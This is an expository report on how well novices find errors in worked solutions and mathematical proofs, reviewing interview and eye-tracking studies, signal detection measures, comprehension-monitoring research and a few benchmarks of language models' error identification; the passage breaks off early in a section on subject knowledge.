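# How well novices find errors in worked solutions and step-by-step arguments

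## What does checking a worked solution involve, and how is it measured?

People often have to judge whether written reasoning is correct without knowing much about its subject, as when a student checks a classmate's homework or someone asks an AI system a question and gets a step-by-step answer. Researchers in mathematics education, science education and psychology have studied how well people do this, mostly by having students check proofs or solutions to school problems. In this report, a novice is anyone who knows little about the solution's subject, whatever their general ability, so a historian checking calculus counts as a novice.

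A worked solution is a problem with its answer and the steps that lead to it, written out for a reader. Take this solution to the equation x² = 3x:

1. Write the equation as x · x = 3 · x.
2. Divide both sides by x. This gives x = 3.
3. Check: 3² = 9 and 3 · 3 = 9, so the answer is x = 3.

The answer is incomplete because 0 also satisfies the equation (0² = 3 · 0). The division in step 2 removed that solution. All the arithmetic is correct, and the check in step 3 shows that 3 is a solution, but not that it is the only one.

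### Steps and their warrants

The error in step 2 is in the reason for moving from one line to the next. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock call such a reason a warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 work. On their account, a proof is a series of statements ending in the theorem, and most steps need a warrant that lets the reader conclude the new statement from earlier ones and known definitions and theorems. Proof writers often leave the warrant out, especially when they think it is easy to infer. The unwritten warrant in step 2 is that dividing both sides of an equation by the same number keeps them equal. This holds for every number except zero, and the solution doesn't rule out that x is zero.

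At each step, a reader going line by line must therefore notice that the step needs a warrant, work out which warrant the author had in mind, and judge whether it holds. A novice can fail at any of these tasks, and the failures look alike to an observer because in each case the reader accepts the step. For example, one novice might read "divide both sides by x" as an instruction and not notice that it involves a claim, while another might remember the rule about division but forget the exception for zero. Experts do not always do all three tasks either. Inglis and Alcock cite Keith Weber's observations of mathematicians who bridged a gap by trying examples or supplying their own informal argument. That can be enough to accept a step, but a reader who wants to reject one for a bad warrant presumably has to know which warrant the author meant.

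A step can be unjustified even when its conclusion is true. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, analysed four arguments that students had written for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. One argument runs roughly, "n² = 3x, so n · n = 3x, thus 3 divides n". Given the starting assumption, every line is true, including the last. But nothing justifies the "thus", and filling the gap would amount to proving the theorem. A reader who checks only whether each line is true will therefore accept the argument.

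An argument can also contain errors that have no bearing on whether it holds. Another of the four arguments has a line with four separate errors, which Selden and Selden call extraneous because the conclusion in the next line repeats an earlier assumption and so doesn't depend on them. The argument fails for other reasons. Counting errors and judging an argument are different tasks, so researchers have to state which one they asked participants to do.

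Selden and Selden reserve "argument" for deductive reasoning that may or may not be correct, and "proof" for an argument that succeeds. In *Research on the teaching and learning of proof*, Stylianides, Stylianides and Weber find that education researchers do not agree on what "proof" means. They define it relative to a particular class, as an argument that starts from true statements the class accepts without further justification and uses valid forms of reasoning and suitable forms of expression that the class knows or could grasp. So a text might be a proof for one class but leave out too much for another.

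Readers' judgments of a proof are hard to mark right or wrong when experts disagree about whether it is valid. Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians to judge six short purported proofs. The mathematicians consistently judged the three with clear mistakes invalid, but they disagreed widely about the rest and split six to six on one. Inglis and Alcock therefore did not report how many "correct" answers anyone gave. Scores on proofs are only as reliable as the answer key used to mark them. This problem is seldom as serious for ordinary worked solutions. For example, x = 3 is clearly not the full answer to x² = 3x, because x = 0 is also a solution.

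### Reading to validate and reading to understand

Proof validation is reading a purported proof to judge whether it proves its theorem. Selden and Selden describe a process, often much longer and more complex than the text itself, in which the validator asks and answers questions, recalls definitions and constructs small subproofs to fill gaps. Someone reading to understand, by contrast, trusts the author or source enough to assume, at least at first, that the argument is valid, and tries to see how it works. People presumably read most textbook solutions this way. The two kinds of reading differ in the reader's goal, though they might look much the same to an onlooker.

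Selden and Selden draw a distinction, useful for any worked solution, between assenting to a step, which means consciously agreeing with it, if only for a moment, and reading it passively, which means letting the words go by in inner speech. They count passive reading as an error of validation even when the proof is correct and the reader believes it, because such a reader has not tested the step and could not really know that the proof was correct. A test must include flawed solutions to detect passive reading, because on a sound solution a reader who tested every line and one who accepted every line without testing it both answer "correct" and get the mark.

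### Four tasks under one name

"Finding the error" can mean several things. With x² = 3x they come apart easily:

- **Detection** is judging that the solution contains an error somewhere. A reader can manage it without looking at the steps at all, by trying x = 0 in the original equation.
- **Localisation** is pointing to the step where the error occurs, here the division.
- **Explanation** is saying why the step is wrong: x might be zero, and division by zero is not allowed.
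- **Repair** is producing a correct solution, for instance by rewriting the equation as x(x − 3) = 0, which gives x = 0 or x = 3.

These tasks have no fixed order of difficulty, because someone who can solve the equation from scratch can correct the solution without finding the faulty line.

Language models can score very differently on the four tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested each task separately, using flawed solutions to mathematical word problems. On one of their two problem sets, GPT-4, a 2023 model that later systems have long since surpassed, detected an error in 93% of cases, located the first wrong step in 84%, classified the type of error correctly in 52% and reached the right answer in 88%. The older GPT-3.5 detected an error in 55% of cases and located it in 15%. These results show that a detection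 score cannot stand in for a localisation score, although they are out of date as a measure of what AI can do and do not measure how well people do.

The figure for naming the type of error may be low partly because Li and colleagues used nine categories, and a single mistake can plausibly fit more than one. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) merges mathematical errors with logical inconsistencies because models so often mistook one for the other.

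Scoring localisation requires a rule for later steps, because one mistake usually carries into the steps that follow. Suppose a solution gets x = 2 where it should have got x = 3, and then uses the 2 correctly. The later steps reason validly from a wrong value, so they could be marked either right or wrong. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test for language models, avoids this choice by asking only for the earliest erroneous step, or for a statement that all the steps are correct. The 2025 paper on premises instead labels inherited errors separately. A study of human readers also has to choose a rule, because a reader who circles the last line of a solution, where the answer is visibly wrong, will count as a success under one rule and a failure under another.

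The source of the errors also matters. Selden and Selden used arguments that students had written. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 turn correct solutions into wrong ones by adding a single error to one step. Planting errors gives the experimenter control, but the 2025 paper concludes from its results that altered solutions are not a reliable guide to how well a model identifies genuine errors. This may not hold for human readers, but it is a reason for some caution about experiments that rely only on planted errors.

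### Hits, false alarms and false acceptances

Suppose a reader checks 100 worked solutions, of which 20 are flawed, and gives these verdicts:

| | Reader rejects | Reader accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound solutions | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a reader checks 100 solutions, 20 of which are flawed. The hit rate is the share of flawed solutions that the reader rejects, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound solutions that the reader rejects, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. A false acceptance is a flawed solution that the reader judges to be correct. The eight false acceptances are 40% of the flawed solutions but only 10% of the 80 solutions that the reader accepted. Somebody who means to rely on the accepted solutions will care most about this last figure.

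The reader gave the right verdict on 84 of the 100 solutions, so accuracy is 84%. Only 20 of the solutions were flawed, so accepting every solution unread would have scored 80%. Readers who differ widely in how well they find errors can also have the same accuracy. A reader would score 84% by rejecting four flawed solutions and nothing else, or by catching all 20 flawed solutions and wrongly rejecting 16 sound ones.

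Accuracy also moves when the mix of solutions changes, even if the reader does not. Keep the hit rate at 60% and the false-alarm rate at 10%, and vary only the share of flawed solutions:

| Share flawed | Reader's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88.5% | 95% | 2% |
| 20% | 84% | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 31% |
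| 80% | 66% | 20% | 64% |

Suppose a reader catches 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones. If p is the share of solutions that are flawed, the reader's accuracy is 0.6p + 0.9(1 − p), while accepting every solution gives an accuracy of 1 − p. Checking is more accurate only when p exceeds one seventh, or about 14%. Below that, the reader rejects more correct solutions than flawed ones, but checking still catches 60% of the flawed solutions and may be well worth doing if errors have serious consequences. Accuracy therefore means little without the share of flawed solutions, and a figure from an experiment in which half the solutions were wrong does not carry over to a setting where 5% are.

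In the extreme case, a test contains only flawed solutions. All 1,800 test solutions in Li and colleagues' study contain an error, so the reported detection accuracy is only a hit rate, and a program that always answered "wrong" would score 100%. One small model, LLaMA-2-7B, classified 54% of the solutions in one set as wrong when that was the only question. When it also had to identify the first wrong step, it classified 91% of the same solutions as wrong but identified that step correctly in only 18%. Without correct solutions in the test, nobody can tell whether the model became better at detecting errors or just more likely to call any solution wrong. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake.

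### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates two things: how well a person can tell two kinds of item apart, and how inclined they are to give one answer or the other. When the items are worked solutions, each one arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Flawed solutions arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap because some sound solutions look odd and some flawed ones look convincing. The reader rejects a solution when suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion.

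Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for flawed and for sound solutions, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between those averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, where H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

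d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

For the reader of the 100 solutions, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51. A d′ of zero would mean no ability to tell flawed from sound. A value of 1.53 implies that the reader, shown one flawed and one sound solution side by side, would pick out the flawed one about 86% of the time. The positive c indicates a lean towards accepting. (Some authors drop the minus sign in the second formula, which reverses the meaning.)

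If the same reader becomes suspicious enough to lose the bias toward accepting solutions, but gains no skill, the hit rate rises to 78% and the false-alarm rate to 22%. The reader now catches about 16 of the 20 flawed solutions instead of 12, but accuracy drops to 78%, below the score for accepting everything. Wixted gives a similar example from memory research, in which two people with the same d′ of 2.0 score 84% and 74% correct. A warning that raises novices' hit rate may therefore have taught them nothing about finding errors, so it is important to check whether false alarms rose too.

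The d′ formula assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for sound and flawed solutions. Researchers can test this assumption with graded ratings of certainty, but not with plain accept-or-reject verdicts. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, which happens often in small studies. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual correction is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items of that kind. Only one of Selden and Selden's four arguments is a proof, so n is 1 for the sound items, and the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5 whether the student accepted the proof or rejected it. A d′ for any single student would therefore be useless. Percent correct can also mislead with such a set, because a student who rejected all four arguments without reading them would score 75%.

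## How often do novices notice that an argument is wrong?

Much of the research on this question goes back to a small set of interviews. Selden and Selden showed their four student-written arguments to eight undergraduates, one at a time, and asked whether each one proved that n is a multiple of 3 whenever n² is. The eight were the whole class of an introductory proofs course at a US state university. All had studied calculus, and half were training to teach mathematics in secondary schools. They had some reason to suspect errors, because the interviewer told them that students like themselves had submitted the arguments in a take-home test.

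### Eight students and four arguments

One of the four arguments is a sound proof. If n is not a multiple of 3, then it equals 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some integer k. Squaring gives 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 in the first case and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1 in the second. Neither is a multiple of 3, so n² can be a multiple of 3 only if n is.

The other three arguments fail. Here is one of them, lightly reworded:

1. Let n be a positive integer such that n² is a multiple of 3.
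2. Then n = 3m, where m is a positive integer.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. This is 3m times 3m, which shows that m is a multiple of 3.

The main flaw is in step 2. From step 1, the writer can say that n² is a multiple of 3, but in step 2 the writer says that n is, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The algebra in step 3 is correct but proves the converse of the theorem, that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². Step 4 also names the wrong quantity. The same four lines would seem to prove the theorem with 4 in place of 3, but that version is false, because 6² = 36 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not. Its converse is still true, since the square of any multiple of 4 is a multiple of 4.

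Of the remaining two, the "gap argument" goes straight from n · n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The "odd–even argument" treats odd and even numbers separately, contains several errors, and concludes that n is a multiple of 3 because n² has a factor of 3.

The table shows how many of the eight students judged each argument correctly or incorrectly at first reading and at the end of the interview.

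| Argument | First: right | First: wrong | First: unsure | End: right | End: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Odd–even argument | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Gap argument | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Converse argument | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| All four | 15 | 8 | 9 | 26 | 6 |

The share of correct verdicts rose from 46% at first reading to 81% by the end. On the three flawed arguments alone, it rose from 42% (10 of 24) to 75% (18 of 24).

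Most of this gain came from students who had been unsure. The number of wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six, while the nine "unsure" answers disappeared. The exception was the converse argument, on which wrong verdicts fell from four to one. One student read it aloud, said she thought it was a proof, and tried to tidy its wording. After several questions from the interviewer and 30 seconds of silence, she said it wasn't a proof. She went from one right verdict at first reading to four at the end.

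The interviewer, who also taught the course, asked questions, explained conventions and helped students repair small slips, but never said whether an argument was a proof. Even with this help, students did not always reach the right verdict. One student wondered whether the odd–even argument was allowed to split the numbers that way, learned that any split is fine if the cases cover everything, and then said the argument looked like a proof. Another spent 15 minutes on the same argument before accepting it, apart from a minor notation problem.

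Selden and Selden attribute the improvement largely to the conversation with the interviewer. But by the end the students had also seen all four arguments, had read each at least twice, and could no longer answer "unsure". The 81% is therefore a measure of what these students could do in about an hour with a teacher who kept them thinking, and a novice reading alone would probably do less well. The students don't seem to have simply become more suspicious, since all eight accepted the sound proof at the end, but this is weak evidence because only one of the arguments was sound.

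### Right verdicts for poor reasons

A student can also reject a flawed argument without having found the flaw. One of the eight rejected the gap argument, saying she did not understand its reasoning, and accepted the converse argument because it was the easiest to understand. She seems to have judged both by how well she understood them, and was right only about the gap argument. A detection score counts that rejection as a success.

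Another study found a large gap between rejecting an argument and knowing what is wrong with it. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber describes a 2005 experiment with Lara Alcock in which 13 mathematics undergraduates judged a flawed proof in real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. The proof relied on a false, unstated warrant. Such a warrant might be that a sequence must grow without limit if every term is larger than the one before, which is false because the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on always increases but never reaches 1. Six of the 13 students (46%) rejected the proof, but only two (15%) did so for legitimate mathematical reasons. The 46% hit rate is the relevant figure for a reader deciding whether to trust a solution, while 15% is closer to the relevant figure for someone who has to correct the solution or explain the problem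 to its author.

Practising teachers have trouble with this task too. Weber also describes a 2002 study in which Eric Knuth interviewed 16 highly qualified high school teachers. They had serious difficulty judging proofs, and many were willing to accept flawed ones. This may be the most worrying result for schools, since teachers decide whether a pupil's reasoning is acceptable.

Inglis and Alcock tested 18 first-year mathematics students, who had no interviewer to help them and could not answer "unsure". The students gave 54 verdicts on the three arguments with clear mistakes, and 26 of these (48%) were rejections. The hit rates in the three groups of students are 42%, 46% and 48%, but the samples are too small to show that the true rates are this close. With 13 readers and one argument, for example, a 95% confidence interval around 46% runs from about 23% to 71%.

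### What mathematicians make of the same arguments

Selden and Selden assumed that mathematicians agree almost uniformly about arguments at this level, but did not test this. Weber tested it by giving the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians, none of them specialists in number theory, who thought aloud as they read. They knew that the arguments were presented as the work of students on an introductory proof course. Six finished all four in under ten minutes.

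All eight rejected the odd–even argument and the converse argument. Seven accepted the sound proof, and the eighth rejected it because its opening lines were awkward. Five said the gap argument was invalid, two said it was valid, and one would not decide without knowing more about the course.

The disagreement over the gap argument was about what the student was entitled to assume. All eight mathematicians saw that a standard theorem would fill the gap: if a prime number divides a product, it divides at least one of the numbers multiplied. Since 3 is prime and divides n · n, it must divide n. (The version with 4 breaks down because 4 is not prime.) But the mathematicians did not know whether the student's class had already proved this theorem. One reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class had, concluded that the student had left out the part that needed proving, and rejected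 the argument. Another called it a correct and valid proof, but thought that students who had not yet proved the theorem could not use it.

Weber added four harder arguments, one of them deliberately flawed. Its conclusion, that infinitely many primes are one more than a multiple of 4, is true. But it relies on the false claim that every number one more than a multiple of 4 has a prime factor that is also one more than a multiple of 4. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. All eight mathematicians rejected this argument.

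The argument about primes, the odd–even argument and the converse argument are also the three that Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians all rejected. Across the two studies, all 20 mathematicians rejected all three arguments, while the first-year students rejected them 48% of the time. This seems to be the cleanest comparison of experts and novices in these studies, because the experts agreed on all three arguments.

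Even mathematicians sometimes cannot decide whether a proof is valid. Weber gave eight of them a valid proof adapted from a published article, which was one of the harder arguments in the study. Four accepted it, and the other four could not convince themselves that one of its steps was right in the time they had. Three of them gave no verdict, and the fourth said "probably valid" but wanted more time to confirm it.

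### Missed errors or different standards?

When experts disagree about a proof, some may have missed an error, or they may all have seen the same thing and disagree about whether it matters. Inglis and Alcock suggest a way to distinguish these cases, which is that a mathematician who accepted the proof because they missed an error should quickly change their mind after talking to one who rejected it.

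Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof from undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the proof a reason that others had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their verdict. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, as one would expect if the two groups work to different standards.

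I find it hard to explain these results by missed errors alone.

The objection to the proof differs from the error in the converse argument. Most of the mathematicians who accepted the proof kept their verdict after reading the objection, whereas no mathematician in either of the smaller studies excused the error. Some of the acceptances may still have been careless, since people sometimes stick to a verdict out of pride, and the mathematicians who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it.

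Standards also depend on who wrote the proof. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's, generally because they would expect the student to justify more. Four said they were more willing to assume a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it.

Marks vary even more than verdicts. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), four professors scored seven student proofs out of 10, and their scores differed by 3 points or more on at least four of them. The professors largely agreed on what makes a proof good, and logical correctness was among the most important qualities. But a mark also depends on how serious the professor thinks an error is and what they think the student had in mind, so two professors can find the same mistake and deduct different amounts. A low mark is therefore not a reliable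 sign that a proof contains an error.

### Do novices judge at chance?

Weber, like Inglis and Alcock, describes the eight students in the original interviews as performing at chance level before they had help. Selden and Selden say, a little more cautiously, that the students would probably have done about as well by chance on a test. The claim is based on 46% of first verdicts being right, but this figure counts every "unsure" as a failure. The students gave a definite verdict in 23 of the 32 cases and were right in 15 of those (65%). Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 15 of 23 right about one time in ten, so the data are compatible with guessing but do not establish it.

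The pattern of the verdicts does not look much like guessing either. At first reading, no student rejected the sound proof, while ten of the 24 verdicts on flawed arguments were rejections. The first-year students in the later study look closer to chance. Seven of the 18 (39%) rejected the sound proof, which is not far below their 48% rejection rate for the clearly flawed arguments. However, five of the 12 mathematicians in that study also rejected the sound proof, so it is hard to say how many of the seven students made a mistake.

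Despite these problems, the results support a narrower claim. Students working without help failed more than half the time to reject the odd–even and converse arguments, which all 20 mathematicians rejected. The eight interviewed students rejected these two arguments in six of 16 first verdicts and 12 of 16 final ones, and the 18 first-year students rejected them in 16 of 36 verdicts. These figures, which exclude the sound proof and the gap argument, give the students' hit rate whether or not they were guessing.

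This evidence still rests on two arguments for one theorem, both a few lines long, and on 26 students at two universities. The later studies reused the original arguments, which makes the results easy to compare but means that any peculiarity of those arguments carries over. The readers were university mathematics students who knew what a multiple of 3 was and knew that their task was to decide whether the arguments worked. People who have never studied proofs would presumably catch fewer errors, but none of these experiments included any.

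## What do novices look at when they read an argument?

In 2005 Keith Weber and Lara Alcock suggested that students find proofs hard to judge because at each line they may have to notice that the step needs a warrant, infer the warrant and judge it. In the converse argument about multiples of 3, for example, a reader has to notice that "n = 3m" is a conclusion and doesn't just define m. The warrant needed for this step is the theorem itself, which is true, so a reader who infers that warrant may well approve of it.

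Weber and Alcock did not say which of these tasks students fail at, and we cannot work this out from verdicts alone. So Inglis and Alcock recorded people's eye movements as they read.

### An eye-tracking experiment

The recordings come from their 2012 experiment, in which 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students judged six arguments. Everyone was from Loughborough University in the UK, and the students had taken two semesters of calculus and linear algebra with proofs. Each person sat alone at a screen with hidden infrared cameras and could take as long as they liked. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people to think aloud in front of an interviewer, which may change how they read.

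A reader's eyes rest on one spot for roughly 150 to 500 milliseconds (a fixation) and then jump to another (a saccade). Readers take in nothing during the jump, so fixations are a reasonable but imperfect record of what they are attending to.

The two groups did not differ significantly in total reading time, so hurrying seems unlikely to explain the students' worse verdicts. However, a study of 30 people could miss a moderate difference.

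The mathematicians looked hard for warrants even in an argument on which they split six to six. This was a calculus proof that finds the integral of 1/x by taking a limit and justifies a key step with the phrase "by properties of e". One mathematician objected that it was unclear how the author defined the exponential function and the logarithm. She said that courses usually define the logarithm by this integral and only then prove limits like the one in the proof. She suspected that the argument worked, but could not tell what it assumed.

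### Formulae, words and looking back

Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Both groups spent a similar amount of time on the formulae over the six arguments (370 seconds for students and 349 for mathematicians), so the shares differed because the mathematicians spent longer on the words. The percentages imply that mathematicians spent roughly seven minutes on the words and students roughly five.

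Selden and Selden had already suggested, from their interviews, that students concentrate on notation and calculation at the expense of logical structure. The eye movements fit this, because the logic of a proof is mostly in its words. In the argument about primes, for example, the false claim about prime factors is an English sentence with no algebra to check. The students' fixations on formulae were also longer on average (433 milliseconds against 343), perhaps because they found the symbols harder to process. That difficulty alone would not explain why they gave less time to the words.

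The verdicts on individual arguments may reflect the same habit. The sound proof, the converse argument and the calculus proof consist largely of correct algebra, and each was accepted by 11 of the 18 students. Only four students accepted the gap argument, which contains almost no calculation. Eight and nine accepted the other two arguments. Six arguments are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are roughly what one would expect if students judged an argument by its algebra.

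The mathematicians also moved between lines more often, 79 times per argument compared with the students' 53. Most of the extra moves were between neighbouring lines. To test whether these were searches for warrants, Inglis and Alcock looked at the argument about primes. They judged that six of its transitions between lines needed a warrant and that two, such as the transition to a line that only defines a new number, did not. They then counted how often a reader's eyes went from a line to the one above it and back. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at transitions that needed a warrant than at the others, and students did it 5.0 more times.

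Two things weaken this evidence. First, the counts appear to be totals, and three times as many transitions needed a warrant as did not, so anyone who glanced back more often at every transition would show a bigger gap between the two kinds. Second, the difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.046).

Inglis and Alcock give two possible explanations. Mathematicians may be better at recognising when a step needs a warrant, or students may recognise this too but put less effort into searching for one. They support the second explanation by pointing out that the students also looked back more where a warrant was needed. But this comparison has the same problem with totals, so it remains unclear whether the students fail at recognising the need for a warrant or at searching for one.

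Eye-tracking also cannot distinguish inferring a warrant from judging it. A student who looks back and forth three times around the false claim about prime factors may have inferred nothing, or may have considered the claim carefully and believed it. A reader can see that the claim is false by thinking of the number 9, which they can do while looking anywhere.

It is also unclear whether looking back helps. Inglis and Alcock compared mathematicians with students, but did not examine whether students who looked back more caught more errors. The mathematicians knew far more mathematics, which may explain both their eye movements and why they caught the errors.

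### Do experts skim first?

Readers can check a proof by its overall structure as well as line by line. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine research mathematicians and distinguished "zooming in" on individual steps from "zooming out" to the methods that structure the argument. A reader who zooms out treats a series of steps as a single move, such as "split into two cases", and asks whether the moves together would prove the theorem. One mathematician said that he looks for the big idea of a proof, and that if it works, the details will probably work too.

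Zooming in has limits when a proof is long. Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that readers may implicitly assign each step a probability of being correct, so that their confidence in the whole proof is the product of these probabilities. If the doubts are independent, a reader who is 95% sure of each of 20 steps would be only 36% sure that all of them are right. Yet mathematicians are often much more confident than this in a published theorem. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite estimates that half of published proofs contain logical errors although most of the theorems are true, and they think zooming out could explain how journals publish mostly true theorems despite these errors.

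Inglis and Alcock's eye-movement recordings did not show mathematicians reading a proof through quickly for an overview before checking the details, although several of the eight mathematicians Weber interviewed for his earlier study said they did this. On average, mathematicians first looked at the last line of an argument after 50% of the reading time, and students after 66%. The figures were almost the same for the sound proof, even though its two cases might have given readers a reason to look for an overview. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she had not done so.

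Weber and Mejia-Ramos replied in 2013 that averages hide variation. They calculated that half of the mathematicians had read through the calculus proof once within 30% of their reading time. Inglis and Alcock answered in *Skimming* that this analysis counted a single early fixation on the last line as a read-through, though a blink or head movement could have caused it. One mathematician's eyes landed on the last line after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return to it until 51%. Inglis and Alcock put the fastest genuine read-through at around 30% of the reading time, and even Weber and Mejia-Ramos thought it would be strange to call that skimming.

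The arguments in that experiment were only a few lines long, so there was little to skim. *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) therefore recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers of 4 to 53 pages, which they chose themselves, as if to write a short review. It counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time. None of the ten did this. Five read more or less straight through, and three went back to reread certain sections. One of the other two got stuck near the beginning, and the other spent much of the time writing notes.

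This seems to conflict with what mathematicians report about themselves. Mejia-Ramos and Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), a follow-up to the interviews, and 92% agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock calculate that if 92% of mathematicians skimmed, the chance of finding no skimmers among ten would be about one in 100 billion. But a mathematician for whom skimming is "not uncommon" may not skim every time, so the calculation overstates the conflict. Inglis and Alcock also acknowledge that mathematicians may use "skim" to mean a much slower reading than the word suggests, perhaps even one that takes an hour.

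The recordings are evidence against the idea that experts skim first, at least on short arguments. They also give some reason to be cautious about people's reports of how they read, and students may know no more about their own reading than mathematicians do. *How Do We Read Formal Claims?* (2023) describes an eye-tracking study of 34 students working on proofs about algorithms. The students' own reports did not accurately identify what was associated with good results.

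### Telling people to check

In a later eye-tracking experiment, experts and novices each read two proofs, one to understand it and the other to judge whether it was valid. The researchers found negligible differences between the two tasks in where people looked, how hard they seemed to be working and how they moved through the text. Perhaps the experts check whatever they read, while the novices don't know what to do differently when asked to check. Eye movements cannot confirm this, because two people can look at the same lines for equally long while asking themselves different questions.

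People can adjust their reading in other circumstances. In Lee, Godwin and Drieghe (2024), 91 university students read prose passages more slowly when comprehension demands were higher, with more and longer fixations and shorter jumps between them. Specific questions can also redirect attention within a mathematical text. *The impact of questions on students’ independent reading of mathematics* (Makri and Jones, 2025) found that a conceptual question led engineering and science students to look more at the explanation in a workbook than at the worked example. But novices who are only asked to judge validity aren't told which part of the text deserves more attention.

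### Missing a contradiction in plain prose

People miss errors even in texts they understand well, as psychologists have found in research on comprehension monitoring, the way readers keep track of whether a text makes sense to them. The difficulty of proofs may therefore not be the only reason novices miss errors in them.

In *Realizing that you don't understand*, Markman (1979) gave primary school children short essays that contradicted themselves. The children noticed explicit contradictions more often than ones that required an inference. An explicit contradiction might be a passage that says a shop is closed on Mondays and later says it is open on Mondays. If the passage instead says later that someone bought bread there the day after Sunday, the reader must infer that the day was Monday. Even 12-year-olds judged many essays with seemingly obvious contradictions to be comprehensible,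 though the children could recall the information when asked, could draw the inferences, and were generally willing to question the experimenter.

In other studies, Markman had the children repeat the sentences, so that they had both conflicting statements in mind at once, or told them in advance that there was a problem. She concluded that to notice a contradiction, a reader has to store the information, draw any necessary inferences, keep both statements in mind and compare them. The children could do all of this, but did not do it spontaneously. A reader of the converse argument has to make a similar comparison, keeping the theorem in mind while reading the proof in order to see that the argument runs the wrong way.

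Readers may also notice something odd and then explain it away. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992), Otero and Kintsch had people read brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many did not notice the contradiction. When later asked to recall the text, these readers often remembered only one of the two statements or neither, or they explained the conflict away.

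Otero and Kintsch simulated these results with a two-stage model of reading. In the construction stage, a reader builds a loose network of ideas from the text and from prior knowledge, including ideas that conflict. In the integration stage, ideas that fit together strengthen one another and the rest fade. All readers give important statements extra weight, but in the simulation those who miss contradictions give them too much, so a statement that conflicts with the main interpretation fades before the reader can object to it. On this account, these readers believe too strongly in their overall interpretation of the text or in what they already thought.

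Something like this may have happened when one of Selden and Selden's students accepted the converse argument and started to tidy its wording. If she had already decided that it was a proof, a line that didn't fit would have looked to her like clumsy writing. The parallel is limited, though, because in the prose experiments both conflicting statements were on the page. A step with a bad warrant may conflict with nothing else in the argument, in which case the reader has to supply the objection from their own knowledge.

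Having the knowledge may not be enough either. In an experiment described in *Text validation*, readers judged whether sentences were consistent with what they had read earlier, and they missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In a further experiment, the researchers turned the same sentences into explicit questions, and accuracy did not differ significantly between inconsistent and consistent items. The readers in the first experiment had apparently missed conflicts with facts they knew.

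*Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (2017) leaves open whether mathematics students miss errors because they reason poorly or because they aren't paying attention. Roy, Inglis and Alcock consider inattention plausible and cite several studies that point that way. Some students who accepted a proof of a theorem's converse later admitted that they had not read the theorem first, so they had nothing to compare the argument with. Undergraduates also often believe that they should be able to understand a proof within 15 minutes without constructing any extra justifications, but in practice they may stop much sooner. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) cites a study by Weber in which students rarely spent more than two minutes evaluating an argument, and some did not seem to think it was their job to resolve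 their own confusion.

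## How much does knowing the subject help?

*Higher-Level Domain-General Skills in Math Problem Solving* (Braithwaite and Shrager, 2025) quotes this problem from a test of reasoning about probability. In a city, 60% of the people are men and 40% are women. Half of the men smoke, and so do 30% of the women. What is the chance that a person picked at random smokes? The answer is 42%, because male smokers make up 60% × 50% = 30% of the people and female smokers make up 40% × 30% = 12%.

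Suppose a student averages 50% and 30% instead, and gets 40%. The arithmetic is correct and the answer is close, but to reject the solution, a reader needs to know that the larger group must count for more in the average. Rereading the solution won't show this, though a reader might work it out by imagining a city with only one woman.

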